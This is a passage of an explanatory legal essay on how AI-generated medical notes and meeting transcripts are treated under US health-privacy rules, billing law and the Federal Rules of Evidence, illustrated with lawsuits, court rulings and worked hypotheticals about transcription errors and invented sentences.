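A clinician's signature turns the draft into an entry in the medical record. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, requires hospitals to have each entry dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for the service. Its guidance on signatures treats AI software like a human scribe. The clinician must sign the entry but doesn't have to state who or what wrote it, so an auditor reading a Medicare patient's note may see only the doctor's name. Police officers in California, by contrast, have to disclose that AI wrote part of a report.

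The system's log can supply some of the missing history. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic patient data. It also requires regular review of the logs. The rule does not list the events a log must contain or require the hospital to keep the AI's first draft. A typical log might show that a doctor opened a 600-word note at 10:42 and signed it 20 seconds later. That would be strong evidence that she did not read it properly, though a longer gap would not prove that she did.

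Patients can also ask for corrections. Suppose a note states that a woman has stopped taking her blood thinner, when she told the doctor she had thought about stopping. If she asks the hospital to correct it, HIPAA's Privacy Rule gives the hospital 60 days to act, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the hospital agrees, it must add or link the correction to the disputed entry and tell the people she names who need to know. It must also tell anyone else it knows has the false information and may rely on it. The rule does not require the hospital to delete the original sentence, which another doctor may already have relied on.

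The hospital can refuse to amend the note if it believes the note is accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the hospital must include it or an accurate summary with later disclosures of the disputed entry. Her file then contains two conflicting versions, and she may not be able to get the recording that would show which is right. A Washington judge has ruled that patients have no right to the audio from an AI notetaker, according to the American Medical Association's article *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge considered the audio administrative, like a doctor's handwritten notes. The comparison is weak when the dispute is about the software, because the audio captures what both people said, while a doctor's rough notes are one person's version of the visit. The decision is one of the first of its kind, and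 other courts may disagree.

### Bills that rest on the note

Insurers use the visit note to check a doctor's charges. In the United States, the price of an office visit usually depends on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. A false sentence in the note can make those decisions look more or less difficult than they were.

An invented diagnosis in an AI note can raise the billing code. For example, a patient might come in for a repeat prescription for well-controlled high blood pressure and discuss no other illness of her own. Under the standard billing codes, one stable long-term illness supports code 99213, for a visit of low complexity. But the AI note adds "diabetes, stable, continue metformin", because she mentioned her husband's diabetes. Two stable long-term illnesses and a decision about prescription drugs support the higher-paying code 99214, for moderate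 complexity. Examinations no longer determine the level of an office visit, so an invented physical examination, like those Fox and colleagues found in notes of telephone calls, would not by itself raise the code, though it could still mislead the next doctor.

An honest mistake of this kind results in an overpayment, which the doctor's practice must return. For Medicare, the general deadline is 60 days after the practice identifies the overpayment. The False Claims Act carries much heavier penalties but requires knowledge, which it defines to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A single false diagnosis would seldom meet that test. A practice that knew its software often produced false diagnoses and kept billing from unread notes would be much more likely to meet it, and the 20-second signatures in its log could be used as evidence.

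### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

In November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo sued the San Diego hospital group Sharp HealthCare over notes that he said wrongly stated he had agreed to be recorded. The complaint alleges that Sharp began using an AI notetaker called Abridge in April 2025, recorded consultations without telling patients, and falsely documented their consent, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

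Saucedo learned of the recording when he read the notes of his visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports his claim that he contacted Sharp, and that it confirmed it had used the tool and apologised. Even if his account is right, an apology for the recording would not establish whether the sentence about consent came from the language model, a template or a member of staff.

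Sharp said that patient safety and privacy are its "top priorities at all times" and that it cannot comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. Saucedo wants damages, a correction to his records and a proper consent process, and he has asked the court to let him represent other patients. No reported ruling has addressed whether the consent entries were false, so the claims remain allegations.

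Even if the recording survives, it may not show whether the patient consented, because a clinician should ask for consent before recording starts. Hospitals can avoid this problem by having the patient repeat the answer once the recorder is on. A separate log entry made when the patient agrees would also be better evidence than a sentence in the visit note, because the software might add that sentence to every note.

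Patients have since brought similar cases elsewhere. A proposed class action filed on 8 April 2026 accuses two other Californian groups, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, of using Abridge without consent, according to TechTarget. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reports a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, Dayton Children's Hospital is accused of letting Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products, according to Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. These suits mainly concern the act of recording and what happened to the audio. Saucedo's suit also alleges that a hospital put a false statement into the medical record that would serve as the hospital's evidence that it had obeyed the law.

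## Proving that a transcript is accurate, and challenging it

A lawyer relying on an AI transcript in a US federal court normally has to show that the recording is genuine and that the text matches it. Unlike a certified court transcript, the transcript of an ordinary business call is not presumed accurate. The Federal Rules of Evidence have no special rule for AI transcripts, so judges apply the general rules on authentication and on proving what a recording contains.

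Suppose a builder, Ms Ortega, sues a school over what its manager, Mr Bell, said on a video call about repairs. In her AI notetaker's transcript, he says, "We'll pay the extra $40,000." The school claims he said, "We'd pay the extra $40,000," and then named a condition.

### Authenticating the recording and the text

Under Rule 901(a), Ortega must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the audio file is what she says it is. This is a low standard. She was on the call, so she can play the file and testify that it is a recording of that conversation. If nobody from the call could testify, someone who knows Bell's voice could identify it, or a technician could explain how the platform makes and stores its recordings.

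She can also replace the live witness with a written certificate. Under Rule 902(11), a custodian certifies that the file is a record the organisation routinely makes and keeps. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic process generated the record and that the process produces accurate results. In both cases she must give the school written notice before the trial and a fair chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

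The school might claim that the audio is a deepfake, but federal judges seldom hear this. Only 15 of the 931 judges who responded to a Federal Judicial Center survey had faced such a challenge, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules. Its working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would require the challenger to produce evidence that generative AI fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

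*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a list of warning signs that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed. They include inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file when a party offers something derived from it. A transcript offered without its audio would show the last sign, although the draft is aimed at fakes, not software errors.

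Even if the audio is genuine, the transcript may not match it. The best proof that it does is testimony from someone who has compared the two. Ortega could testify herself, but the jury would know she has $40,000 at stake, so an independent transcriber would be more convincing.

She can instead authenticate the text under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process that made it and showing that the process produces an accurate result. She might call the supplier's engineer or offer test results. But a low error rate on audiobooks would prove little about accuracy on a call with a poor microphone, where speech recognisers make many more mistakes.

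Average accuracy is also weak evidence about one disputed word. A supplier's advertised figure of 97 per cent, for example, does not show how often the software writes "We'll" correctly or writes it in place of "We'd". Suppose tests on similar audio show that the software writes "We'll" 90 per cent of the time when a speaker says "We'll", and 30 per cent of the time when a speaker says "We'd". If the two versions were equally likely beforehand, a transcript that reads "We'll" raises the probability that the speaker said "We'll" to only 75 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)).

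A Rule 902(13) certificate doesn't solve this problem. Furman's report points out that, under the official note to that rule, the opponent can still object that the information is unreliable. The certificate saves Ortega the cost of bringing an engineer to court, but the jury still has to decide what Bell said.

### The original-recording rule

Rule 1002 requires a party to produce the original recording to prove its contents, unless another rule or a statute makes an exception. Rule 1003 allows an exact copy of the audio in place of the original, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair.

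A transcript is a person's or program's interpretation of the audio, not a copy of it. Under Rule 1001(d), a printout that accurately reflects electronically stored information counts as an original, so an accurate printout of a transcript file is an original of that file, but not of the audio file.

The rule applies only to someone trying to prove the content of the recording. Ortega heard Bell speak, so she can testify from memory about what he said even if a perfect recording exists. A colleague who knows about the call only from the recording cannot do the same.

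Rule 1004 lists the situations in which a party can use other evidence of a recording's content, such as a transcript. For Ortega, the result depends mostly on who lost the audio and why:

| What happened to the audio | Can Ortega use the transcript to prove its content? |
|---|---|
| She still has it | No, she must produce the audio |
| Her notetaker deleted it on schedule, before any dispute | Yes |
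| She deleted it because it hurt her case | No |
| The school has it, knew that she would need it at the hearing, and does not produce it | Yes |
| A third party has it, and no court order can reach it | Yes |

The rules do not rank the substitutes, so she could choose the transcript, her handwritten notes or a witness who has listened to the recording. Under Rule 1008, the jury decides whether the substitute correctly reflects the recording's content. An unchecked transcript can therefore become the main evidence if the recording was innocently deleted after 30 days. Ortega would still have to authenticate the transcript, and by then nobody could compare it with the audio.

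Rule 1006 allows a party to prove the content of long recordings, such as 200 hours of project meetings, with a summary, provided that the party makes the recordings available to the other side. A lawyer might offer an AI summary, but would need a witness who had checked it, because the opponent can search the recordings for anything the language model added or left out.

### Evidence or a listening aid

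When the audio survives, federal judges commonly let jurors read a transcript while they listen, but treat only the recording as evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for criminal trials, what jurors hear controls if it differs from the transcript. If Ortega's transcript has "We'll" and the jurors hear "We'd", they should rely on "We'd".

Whether a transcript is evidence or only an aid matters most after the trial. If it is only an aid, a party cannot defend a verdict by pointing to words that appear in the transcript but not on the recording. But courts generally treat the English translation of a foreign-language recording as evidence, because jurors who do not speak the language cannot check the text by listening. A party who disagrees with the translation has to offer another one or challenge the translator's work.

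In *United States v. Robinson* (1983), the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee set out how a trial judge should check a transcript before jurors see it. Ideally, the two sides agree on the text. If they cannot, the transcriber should confirm that they listened to the tape and transcribed it accurately, and the judge should compare the text with the tape. The court least favoured giving the jury two rival transcripts.

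An AI transcript does not easily satisfy the middle option, because software cannot testify that it listened carefully. A person has to go through the audio and adopt the text as their own. The court also expected judges to remove the parts of a transcript that cover unintelligible passages, which is especially important with speech recognisers because they tend to fill such passages with guesses.

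### How a transcript shapes what listeners hear

The instruction to trust the recording works only if jurors can hear it independently of what they have read. Experiments on unclear speech give reason to doubt that they can.

In *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2014) found that artificially distorted spoken words sounded clearer to listeners who also saw the matching written word. The effect was strongest when the text came before the sound, and it declined once the text appeared more than about an eighth of a second after the sound began. Jurors who follow a transcript usually read slightly ahead of the speaker, so they see the text when it has the most influence.

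An accurate transcript can help listeners make out unclear words, but a wrong one is more dangerous because it can make them hear words that were never said. In a New Zealand murder case, an investigator thought he heard a confession in indistinct sounds during an emergency call, and the country's Supreme Court kept that passage from the jury at a retrial. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks later played the recording to listeners who knew nothing about the case (*Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, 2011). The listeners did not pick out the confession on their own. Once the researchers suggested the words, many listeners heard them, and the impression tended to persist.

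Even without a transcript, jurors' knowledge that the defendant is a criminal suspect may affect what they hear in a recording. *Contextual Biases in the Interpretation of Auditory Evidence* (Lange, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) found that people were more likely to hear degraded speech as incriminating if they believed the speaker was a suspect.

None of these experiments used AI transcripts, and their participants did not hear lawyers argue over the words or discuss them with other jurors. Deliberation might correct some false impressions or spread them. The effect should be much weaker for clear speech, which leaves little room for interpretation.

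A judge can reduce the risk by playing a disputed passage and asking jurors to note what they hear before anyone hands out a transcript. The transcript can also leave the disputed words blank. For Ortega's call, it could read "[disputed] pay the extra $40,000". Rival transcripts are less effective, because jurors would listen for "We'll" or "We'd" and might not consider that Bell said something else. Before trial, an expert or clerk should likewise transcribe the passage without first seeing the software's version.

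### How an opponent attacks a transcript

The school's first step is to get the audio. In a civil case it can demand the file through discovery, and in a federal criminal case the defendant can ask the government for recordings of their own statements. The other material on the list below helps to show how an error arose, or whether someone introduced it later:

| What to ask for | What it can reveal |
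|---|---|
| Original audio, with a separate track for each speaker if one exists | The words themselves; one track may be clear where the combined sound is not |
| Every saved version of the transcript | Whether the disputed word was in the first draft |
| Edit and access logs | Who changed the word, and when |
| Software version and settings | Whether the tool used the wrong language, a custom vocabulary or a filter that drops quiet speech |
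| Tests on similar recordings | How often the software makes this kind of mistake |

Courts have begun to deal with requests for information about AI systems. Berman lists a March 2026 post titled "Discovery Permitted About Development and Use of AI Program". A judge is more likely to order a supplier to produce the settings and logs for one call than its source code, because discovery has to be proportionate to the case.

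If the school has the audio, it can run the software again, as Koenecke and colleagues did to find invented text. If a sentence disappears on the second run, someone should listen to that part of the recording. A sentence that appears both times could still be wrong, because the software may repeat a mistake. If the supplier has replaced the model since the call, nobody can repeat the original run.

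The school can then offer a rival transcript from a transcriber who has not seen Ortega's. That person should mark any uncertain words, since a transcript with no gaps would be open to the same criticism as Ortega's. If the disagreement is over a single sound, a phonetics expert could measure it and explain which consonant fits better, or testify that the recording is too poor to tell.

The surrounding words may be more useful than the disputed one. If Ortega plays only the sentence about $40,000, Rule 106 lets the school have the jurors hear any other part of the conversation that in fairness they should consider at the same time. If Bell's next sentence was "But only if you finish by June", it hardly matters whether he said "We'll" or "We'd".

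Finally, the school can ask the judge to keep the transcript out or to instruct the jury about its limits. Keeping it out is difficult when the main complaint is one wrong word, because the authentication standard is low and judges often leave such disputes to the jury. An instruction should tell jurors that software produced the text, that nobody checked it, and which word the parties dispute, so that they know where to listen carefully.

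### *United States v. Smith*

A federal judge in Michigan dealt with a single wrong word on 15 June 2026. Police in Taylor had arrested a man named Smith, whom prosecutors later charged with the sexual exploitation of children and possession of child pornography. Detectives Philip Collup and Phillip Wengrowski interviewed him the next day, 1 August 2025. After a bathroom break, they gave him a printed copy of his Miranda rights, which include the rights to remain silent and to have a lawyer. He initialled each right to show that he understood it, and Collup began reading them aloud.

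Smith later asked the court to exclude his statements from the interview and the evidence police obtained after entering his home without a warrant. The government gave the defence and the judge an AI-generated transcript of the interview, in which Smith said, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg also listened to the audio and found it clear that Smith had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

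According to eDiscovery Today, which quotes the opinion, Berg explained the discrepancy in a footnote. No court reporter had reviewed or verified the transcript, which the government had supplied "for convenience in following the audio recording", and Berg treated it as a listening aid.

The difference mattered because, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981), police must stop questioning a suspect in custody who asks for a lawyer, until a lawyer is present or the suspect restarts the conversation. The Court later held in *Davis v. United States* (1994) that the request must be clear, and that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was not clear enough. Asking whether one needs a lawyer is not a clear request for one, so Berg held that Smith had not unambiguously invoked his right and had knowingly and voluntarily waived it. He denied the whole motion.

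One wrong word is 12.5 per cent of the eight-word sentence, but only 0.01 per cent of a 10,000-word interview. The word error rate also usually excludes punctuation, so the lost question mark would not count. A supplier could report a transcript with this error as 99.99 per cent accurate.

If the police had deleted the audio, Berg would have had a harder decision. The rules on authentication and original recordings would not have kept the transcript out, because the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not bind a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible. Smith's lawyer could have pointed to a sentence in the government's own document that a judge could reasonably have read as a request for a lawyer.

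The detectives could have testified that he asked a question. They had heard him speak, but ten months had passed by the time of the ruling, and they had an interest in defending the interview. The rest of the transcript might also have helped, since a reply from Collup such as "That's up to you" would have fitted a question better than a demand. Prosecutors could also have looked for other errors in the transcript, but that would have meant attacking a document they had supplied.

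The government has to prove that a suspect more likely than not waived his rights. If the evidence had seemed evenly balanced, Smith would have won on this point, and prosecutors could not have used his later answers in their main case. They could probably still have used them to contradict him if he testified. The dispute over the entry into his home did not depend on the sentence.

The opposite mistake would have been worse for a defendant. If a suspect said "But I need to have an attorney here" and the software wrote "Do I need to have an attorney here?", the transcript would support the police. If the audio had been deleted, he would have only his own testimony against the transcript. He might also have no remedy for the deletion, because under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped a defendant does not violate his constitutional right to due process unless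 the police acted in bad faith.

Berg could correct the error because he had clear audio and listened to it. In a busier court, a lawyer or judge might read only the transcript and have no obvious reason to suspect the sentence was wrong.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have considered a stricter test for some AI evidence. Under Rule 702, a party who calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. If a party offers a program's output through an employee who merely ran the program, Rule 702 may not apply, even if the output is the kind of conclusion an expert would normally give.

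In June 2025 the judiciary's Standing Committee voted to publish a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publication, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure released the text for comment in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). The rule would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if those requirements would apply to a witness giving the same evidence. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

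The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Of these, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared the rule would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

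The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, made the opposite complaint in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), arguing that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. This concern is understandable, because a rule on how to offer AI output without an expert could look like permission to do so. Other critics wanted standards specific to machines. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected to borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The drawback of separate standards is that the same AI output would face one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

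The most basic disagreement was over whether courts need the rule. The Justice Department argued that judges can already demand experts and that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

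In May 2026 the committee considered a substantially revised draft. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for scientific instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. A party would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft does not apply to facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof. Capra gave distances from Google Maps as an example.

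The accompanying note lists matters for the judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and how much the opponent knows about how it works. The judge should also review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether the output can be "reproduced or audited". This is directly relevant to notetakers because retention settings that a clerk chose for convenience could affect whether a court admits the output years later.

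Under the note, evidence that passes Rule 707 would automatically meet the authentication standard in Rule 901(b)(9), but meeting that standard would not be enough to pass Rule 707. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9), a proposal discussed in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. The note also suggests telling jurors that machine output can contain errors and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

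The committee unanimously agreed to study the new draft further at its autumn meeting, with advice from technology experts and practising lawyers, rather than send it out for comment. The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa, writing five days later, describes Rule 901(c) as an unapproved draft and reports no decision on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

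The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, so courts will wait a long time even if the project survives.

### Would Rule 707 cover a transcript?

The redraft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include speech recognisers and language models, since both make predictions. Whether it applies to Ortega's evidence depends mainly on whether a person who gave the same evidence would have to be an expert. The draft does not mention transcripts, so these answers are inferences from its wording:

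| Text offered without an expert | Would a person need expertise? | Would the redraft apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of clear speech | No, anyone who understands the language can write it down | Probably not |
| Transcript of indistinct speech | Often, if ordinary listeners cannot make out the words | Quite possibly |
| AI summary that lists what people said | Usually not | Probably not |
| AI summary that infers agreement, intent or patterns | Sometimes | Depends on the inference |

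When speech is clear, the jury can compare the transcript with the audio, and the software has only replaced manual typing. Speaker labels could require different treatment. A person who knows a speaker can identify their voice without special training, but software that matches voices by measuring them does something closer to a forensic expert's work.

Indistinct speech is harder to classify. Someone who knows Bell well might understand a mumbled word that a stranger would miss, and courts can accept that person's account as ordinary testimony. But if Ortega offers the software's "We'll" because the jury cannot make out the word, she is relying on the software to recognize speech better than people can. A human who claimed that ability would normally have to explain their training and method. Rule 707 should apply to the software for the same reason, and the software is most likely to make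 errors on this kind of audio.

Owens's comparison with Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy data from phones, is useful for thinking about summaries. She accepted that a plain copy may not require an expert, but thought that the courts should apply a different test if someone uses an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in the data. A transcript resembles the copy, though it is less exact. In a summary, the sentence "The school agreed to pay $40,000" may be an inference from several ambiguous remarks. A person can draw that inference without expertise, so the redraft might not cover it, even though it is less reliable than a transcript of clear speech.

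If Rule 707 did apply, Ortega would have to find out which version of the software made the transcript, produce tests on similar calls and explain what the system had kept. Her expert would have almost nothing to examine if the notetaker had deleted the audio, overwritten its first transcript and moved to a new model.

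## Hearsay and the business-records exception

Proving that a transcript matches the recording establishes what a speaker said, but not whether it was true. A party that wants the jury to believe the speaker must also satisfy the rule against hearsay. American courts have said little about how that rule applies to AI notes. Bloomberg Government described the law on them as "lagging" in January 2026, and the disagreement between courts reported in ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* is about discovery, not hearsay. Lawyers therefore must reason from the general rules and from cases about other machines.

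Suppose a valve bursts at a warehouse company, Harbor Storage, on 2 April and ruins a customer's stock. At the managers' weekly meeting on 9 April, the facilities manager, Ms Reyes, describes the flood and the clean-up. An AI notetaker drafts the minutes. One sentence reads "Ms Reyes reported that the valve burst at about 6 a.m.", which she did say. The next reads "She had inspected the valve on 1 April and found no fault", which nobody said. The customer sues, and Harbor offers the minutes to prove that it looked after the valve. By then the tool has deleted the audio, and Ms Reyes has left the company and cannot be found.

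### Four layers in one sentence

Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, whether spoken, written or made by conduct such as a nod, and the declarant as the person who made it. AI-drafted minutes can have up to four layers. Lawyers have to examine each layer separately because Rule 805 admits hearsay within hearsay only if each part falls under an exception or exclusion.

| Layer | Is it a person's statement? | What Harbor needs |
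|---|---|---|
| Ms Reyes's words at the meeting | Yes | A hearsay exception, probably Rule 803(6) |
| The software's conversion of speech to text | Probably not | Proof that the text is accurate |
| The AI summary | Probably not, though it repeats what people said | Proof that the summary is accurate |
| A secretary's or the managers' adoption of the text | Yes | A hearsay exception, probably Rule 803(6) |

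The answers also depend on what Harbor wants to prove. If it only needs to show that Ms Reyes told her colleagues about the flood on 9 April, her words are not hearsay. A vote to replace every valve isn't hearsay either, because it is an act with consequences rather than a claim that could be true or false. But a secretary's written report that the vote took place is an assertion, so Harbor needs a hearsay exception for it.

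Medical notes have similar layers of hearsay. When a patient describes her symptoms to get treatment, Rule 803(4) covers her words, and Rule 803(6) can cover the doctor's record of them. But the patient who had only thought about stopping her blood thinner never made the statement attributed to her in the note, so Rule 803(4) would not cover it.

### Whether a machine can make a statement

The fullest recent argument that machine-generated data cannot be hearsay comes from a case about telephone records. In 2022 a North Carolina jury convicted Andre Lester of sex offences against a 13-year-old girl. To link him to her, prosecutors used Verizon's log of calls to and from a phone said to be his, and a spreadsheet of about 100 communications between that phone and hers, which a detective had made by filtering the log. Verizon's records custodian had sent a cover letter but no affidavit, so the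 trial judge ruled that the log did not qualify as a business record, but admitted both exhibits under a catch-all hearsay exception. An appeals court then ordered a new trial, partly because Lester could not cross-examine anyone from Verizon.

The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in *State v. Lester*. Justice Earls (2025) wrote that raw data from a machine are "neither hearsay nor testimonial", because a machine is not a person and does not intend to assert anything. She compared such data to the output of a seismograph or a flight recorder. A party still has to authenticate the data, but Lester had not disputed that the files were what the state said they were.

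Furman's May 2026 report for the federal evidence committee calls the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The report was not discussing transcripts, however, and uses the example of a program that compares two works of art.

A transcript, however, mostly repeats what people asserted. Earls herself distinguishes data that a machine generates from records that a computer merely stores, such as emails, which contain "the statements and assertions of a human being" and remain subject to the hearsay rule. Nobody at Verizon asserted that a call began at a certain time, but Ms Reyes did assert that the valve burst at 6 a.m., so her words are as much hearsay in an AI transcript as they would be on a tape.

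This reply addresses hearsay in the speaker's words but not in the conversion of speech to text. When a typist transcribes a recording, the transcript is the typist's written assertion about what the recording contains. An opponent can object to it as hearsay unless the typist testifies or an exception applies. If software produces the transcript, the opponent loses that objection, even though the text may be less reliable. Treating the Verizon log as machine output, for example, spared the prosecutors the sworn foundation they had failed to provide. Treating a transcript the same way would likewise reward a party for leaving people out of the process.

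Several of Earls's reasons also fit a call log better than a notetaker. She describes machines that record events as they happen, without judgement, and that give the same output whatever its purpose. A language model, by contrast, writes its summary after the meeting and selects what to include, and Whisper's invented sentences often change from one run to the next. Earls quotes an earlier decision, according to which a mechanical process cannot "misunderstand", but speech recognisers regularly write the wrong word. In a footnote, she accepts that AI might one day change the analysis and leaves the question open.

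Rule 801 refers to a person, and software is not a person. The most defensible reading is that the conversion of speech to text and the summary are not themselves hearsay, but the human words in them are. Courts therefore have to test the software's work through authentication, the trustworthiness condition in Rule 803(6) or perhaps the proposed Rule 707.

A hallucination is hard to fit into this reading, because nobody said that Ms Reyes had inspected the valve. Strictly speaking, the sentence has no declarant and is not hearsay. This helps Harbor little, because it must satisfy the hearsay rule if it offers the sentence as Ms Reyes's report. It could instead offer the sentence as the software's own output, but that would prove nothing, because the software's only source of information about the valve was the people at the meeting.

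### The conditions of Rule 803(6)

Rule 803(6), in the official December 2024 text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out its conditions in five lettered paragraphs. The first covers both timing and knowledge.

The business-records exception requires a record to have been made at or near the time of the event it is offered to prove. Software finishes AI minutes almost as soon as a meeting ends, so they are timely evidence of what was discussed. But if managers met on 9 April to discuss a valve that had burst a week before, the minutes would be a week late as evidence of when it burst. The rule sets no fixed limit, and a week may well be soon enough.

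The record must also be made by someone with knowledge, or from information that such a person transmitted. Ms Reyes saw the flood and reported it at the meeting. The rule does not require a person to do the writing, so an accurate AI transcript of her report could satisfy this condition.

The organisation must also have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A notetaker that joins every weekly meeting fits these conditions much better than one that a manager switches on occasionally. A written policy like that of ATIS, under which AI notes are tools and not official records, could weaken a company's argument if it later offers the notes as business records. The policy alone wouldn't decide whether the notes qualify, since the rule does not mention official status.

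Somebody then has to prove all this, either by testifying or through a certificate under Rule 902(11). The witness must know how the organisation makes and keeps its minutes, but need not have written them or attended the meeting. For AI minutes, that knowledge should include when the tool runs, who edits its drafts and where the final version goes. A custodian who knows only that the file was in a shared folder would be a poor choice.

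Under the last condition, the record is admitted only if the opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the method or circumstances of preparation, indicate a lack of trustworthiness. The method of preparation is an obvious basis for attacking a draft that software wrote. The rule did not always state who had to prove this. Amendments that took effect in 2014 clarified that the burden is on the opponent, as the Arizona Supreme Court's *Rules 801(d)(1)(B) and 803 (6)-(8)* explains.

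Harbor therefore has to prove every condition except the last. It must show that each is more likely than not to be met, a higher standard than the one for authentication. The standard comes from a 1987 Supreme Court decision, *Bourjaily v. United States*. Some courts have confused it with the lower one, according to Furman's report. A proposed amendment would write the standard into Rule 104(a), and public comment on it runs until 15 February 2027, according to the Judicial Conference's *Federal Rules Published for Public Comment through February 15, 2027* (2026).

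### Three versions of Harbor's minutes

How well the minutes meet these conditions depends on what happened to the draft after 9 April. In one version, the secretary, who attended the meeting, checked the draft against the audio the next day and deleted the sentence about the inspection. In another, she forwarded the draft without reading it, and the managers approved it a week later without reading it either. In a third, the draft stayed in the notetaker and nobody opened it until the lawsuit.

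| Condition | Checked against the audio | Approved unread | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the time | Yes | Yes for the draft; the approval came a week later | Yes |
| From someone with knowledge | Yes | Only for what people really said | Only for what people really said |
| Kept in a regular activity | Yes | Yes | Doubtful if nobody used the notes |
| Regular practice | Yes | Yes | Only if the tool ran at every such meeting |
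| Witness or certificate | The secretary can explain her check | The secretary has to admit there was no check | Someone has to explain how the tool was used |
| No sign of untrustworthiness | Difficult for the customer to attack | Open to attack | Very open to attack |

The checked minutes are ordinary business records. The secretary heard the discussion and later listened to it again, so the text is her own account regardless of who typed it. The minutes no longer help Harbor on the inspection, but only because nobody reported one.

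Harbor can argue that the managers who approved the minutes without reading them were all at the meeting, knew what Ms Reyes had said and had a chance to object. The customer can answer that people cannot apply their knowledge to a text they have not read. The customer's argument seems better, because the usual reason for trusting business records is that a business needs them to be right and takes care over them, and approval without reading is a sign that nobody took care. Because companies approved unread minutes long before AI, a judge might still admit these and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give them.

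The sentence about the inspection should not qualify for the exception in either version where nobody reviewed the draft, because nobody with knowledge transmitted that information. This is hard to prove without the audio, though a surviving transcript may help, as with the invented bonus. The customer could also point out that Harbor has no inspection form for 1 April, or use the notetaker's access log to show that nobody opened the draft.

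The outcome can depend on which condition the customer contests, because the burden of proof differs. Suppose that after hearing all this, the judge thinks it equally likely that Ms Reyes reported an inspection and that the software invented it. Harbor loses if the issue is whether the information came from someone with knowledge, because it must show that this is more likely than not. On trustworthiness, the customer has the burden and so loses. An opponent who suspects a hallucination should therefore raise both objections, starting with knowledge. This may not always work, because a judge can accept general evidence about how a company makes its minutes and leave a disputed sentence to the jury. The judge can also admit the minutes without that sentence.

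Omissions raise a similar problem under Rule 803(7), which lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen. If Ms Reyes had warned the managers about the valve in March and the AI summary left this out, Harbor might offer the March minutes to show that she gave no warning. The rule applies only if the organisation regularly kept records of such matters. Summaries from a tool that often leaves things out may not qualify, and the opponent can again argue that the circumstances show a lack of trustworthiness.

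### Outside speakers and records made for litigation

Rule 803(6) covers information from people inside the organisation more readily than information from visitors. *§ 33.10 Business Records* explains that a record is typically inadmissible if the person who supplied the information had no business duty to do so. In the leading case, *Johnson v. Lutz*, a court excluded a police officer's accident report because it relied on bystanders who, unlike the officer, had no duty to report accurately.

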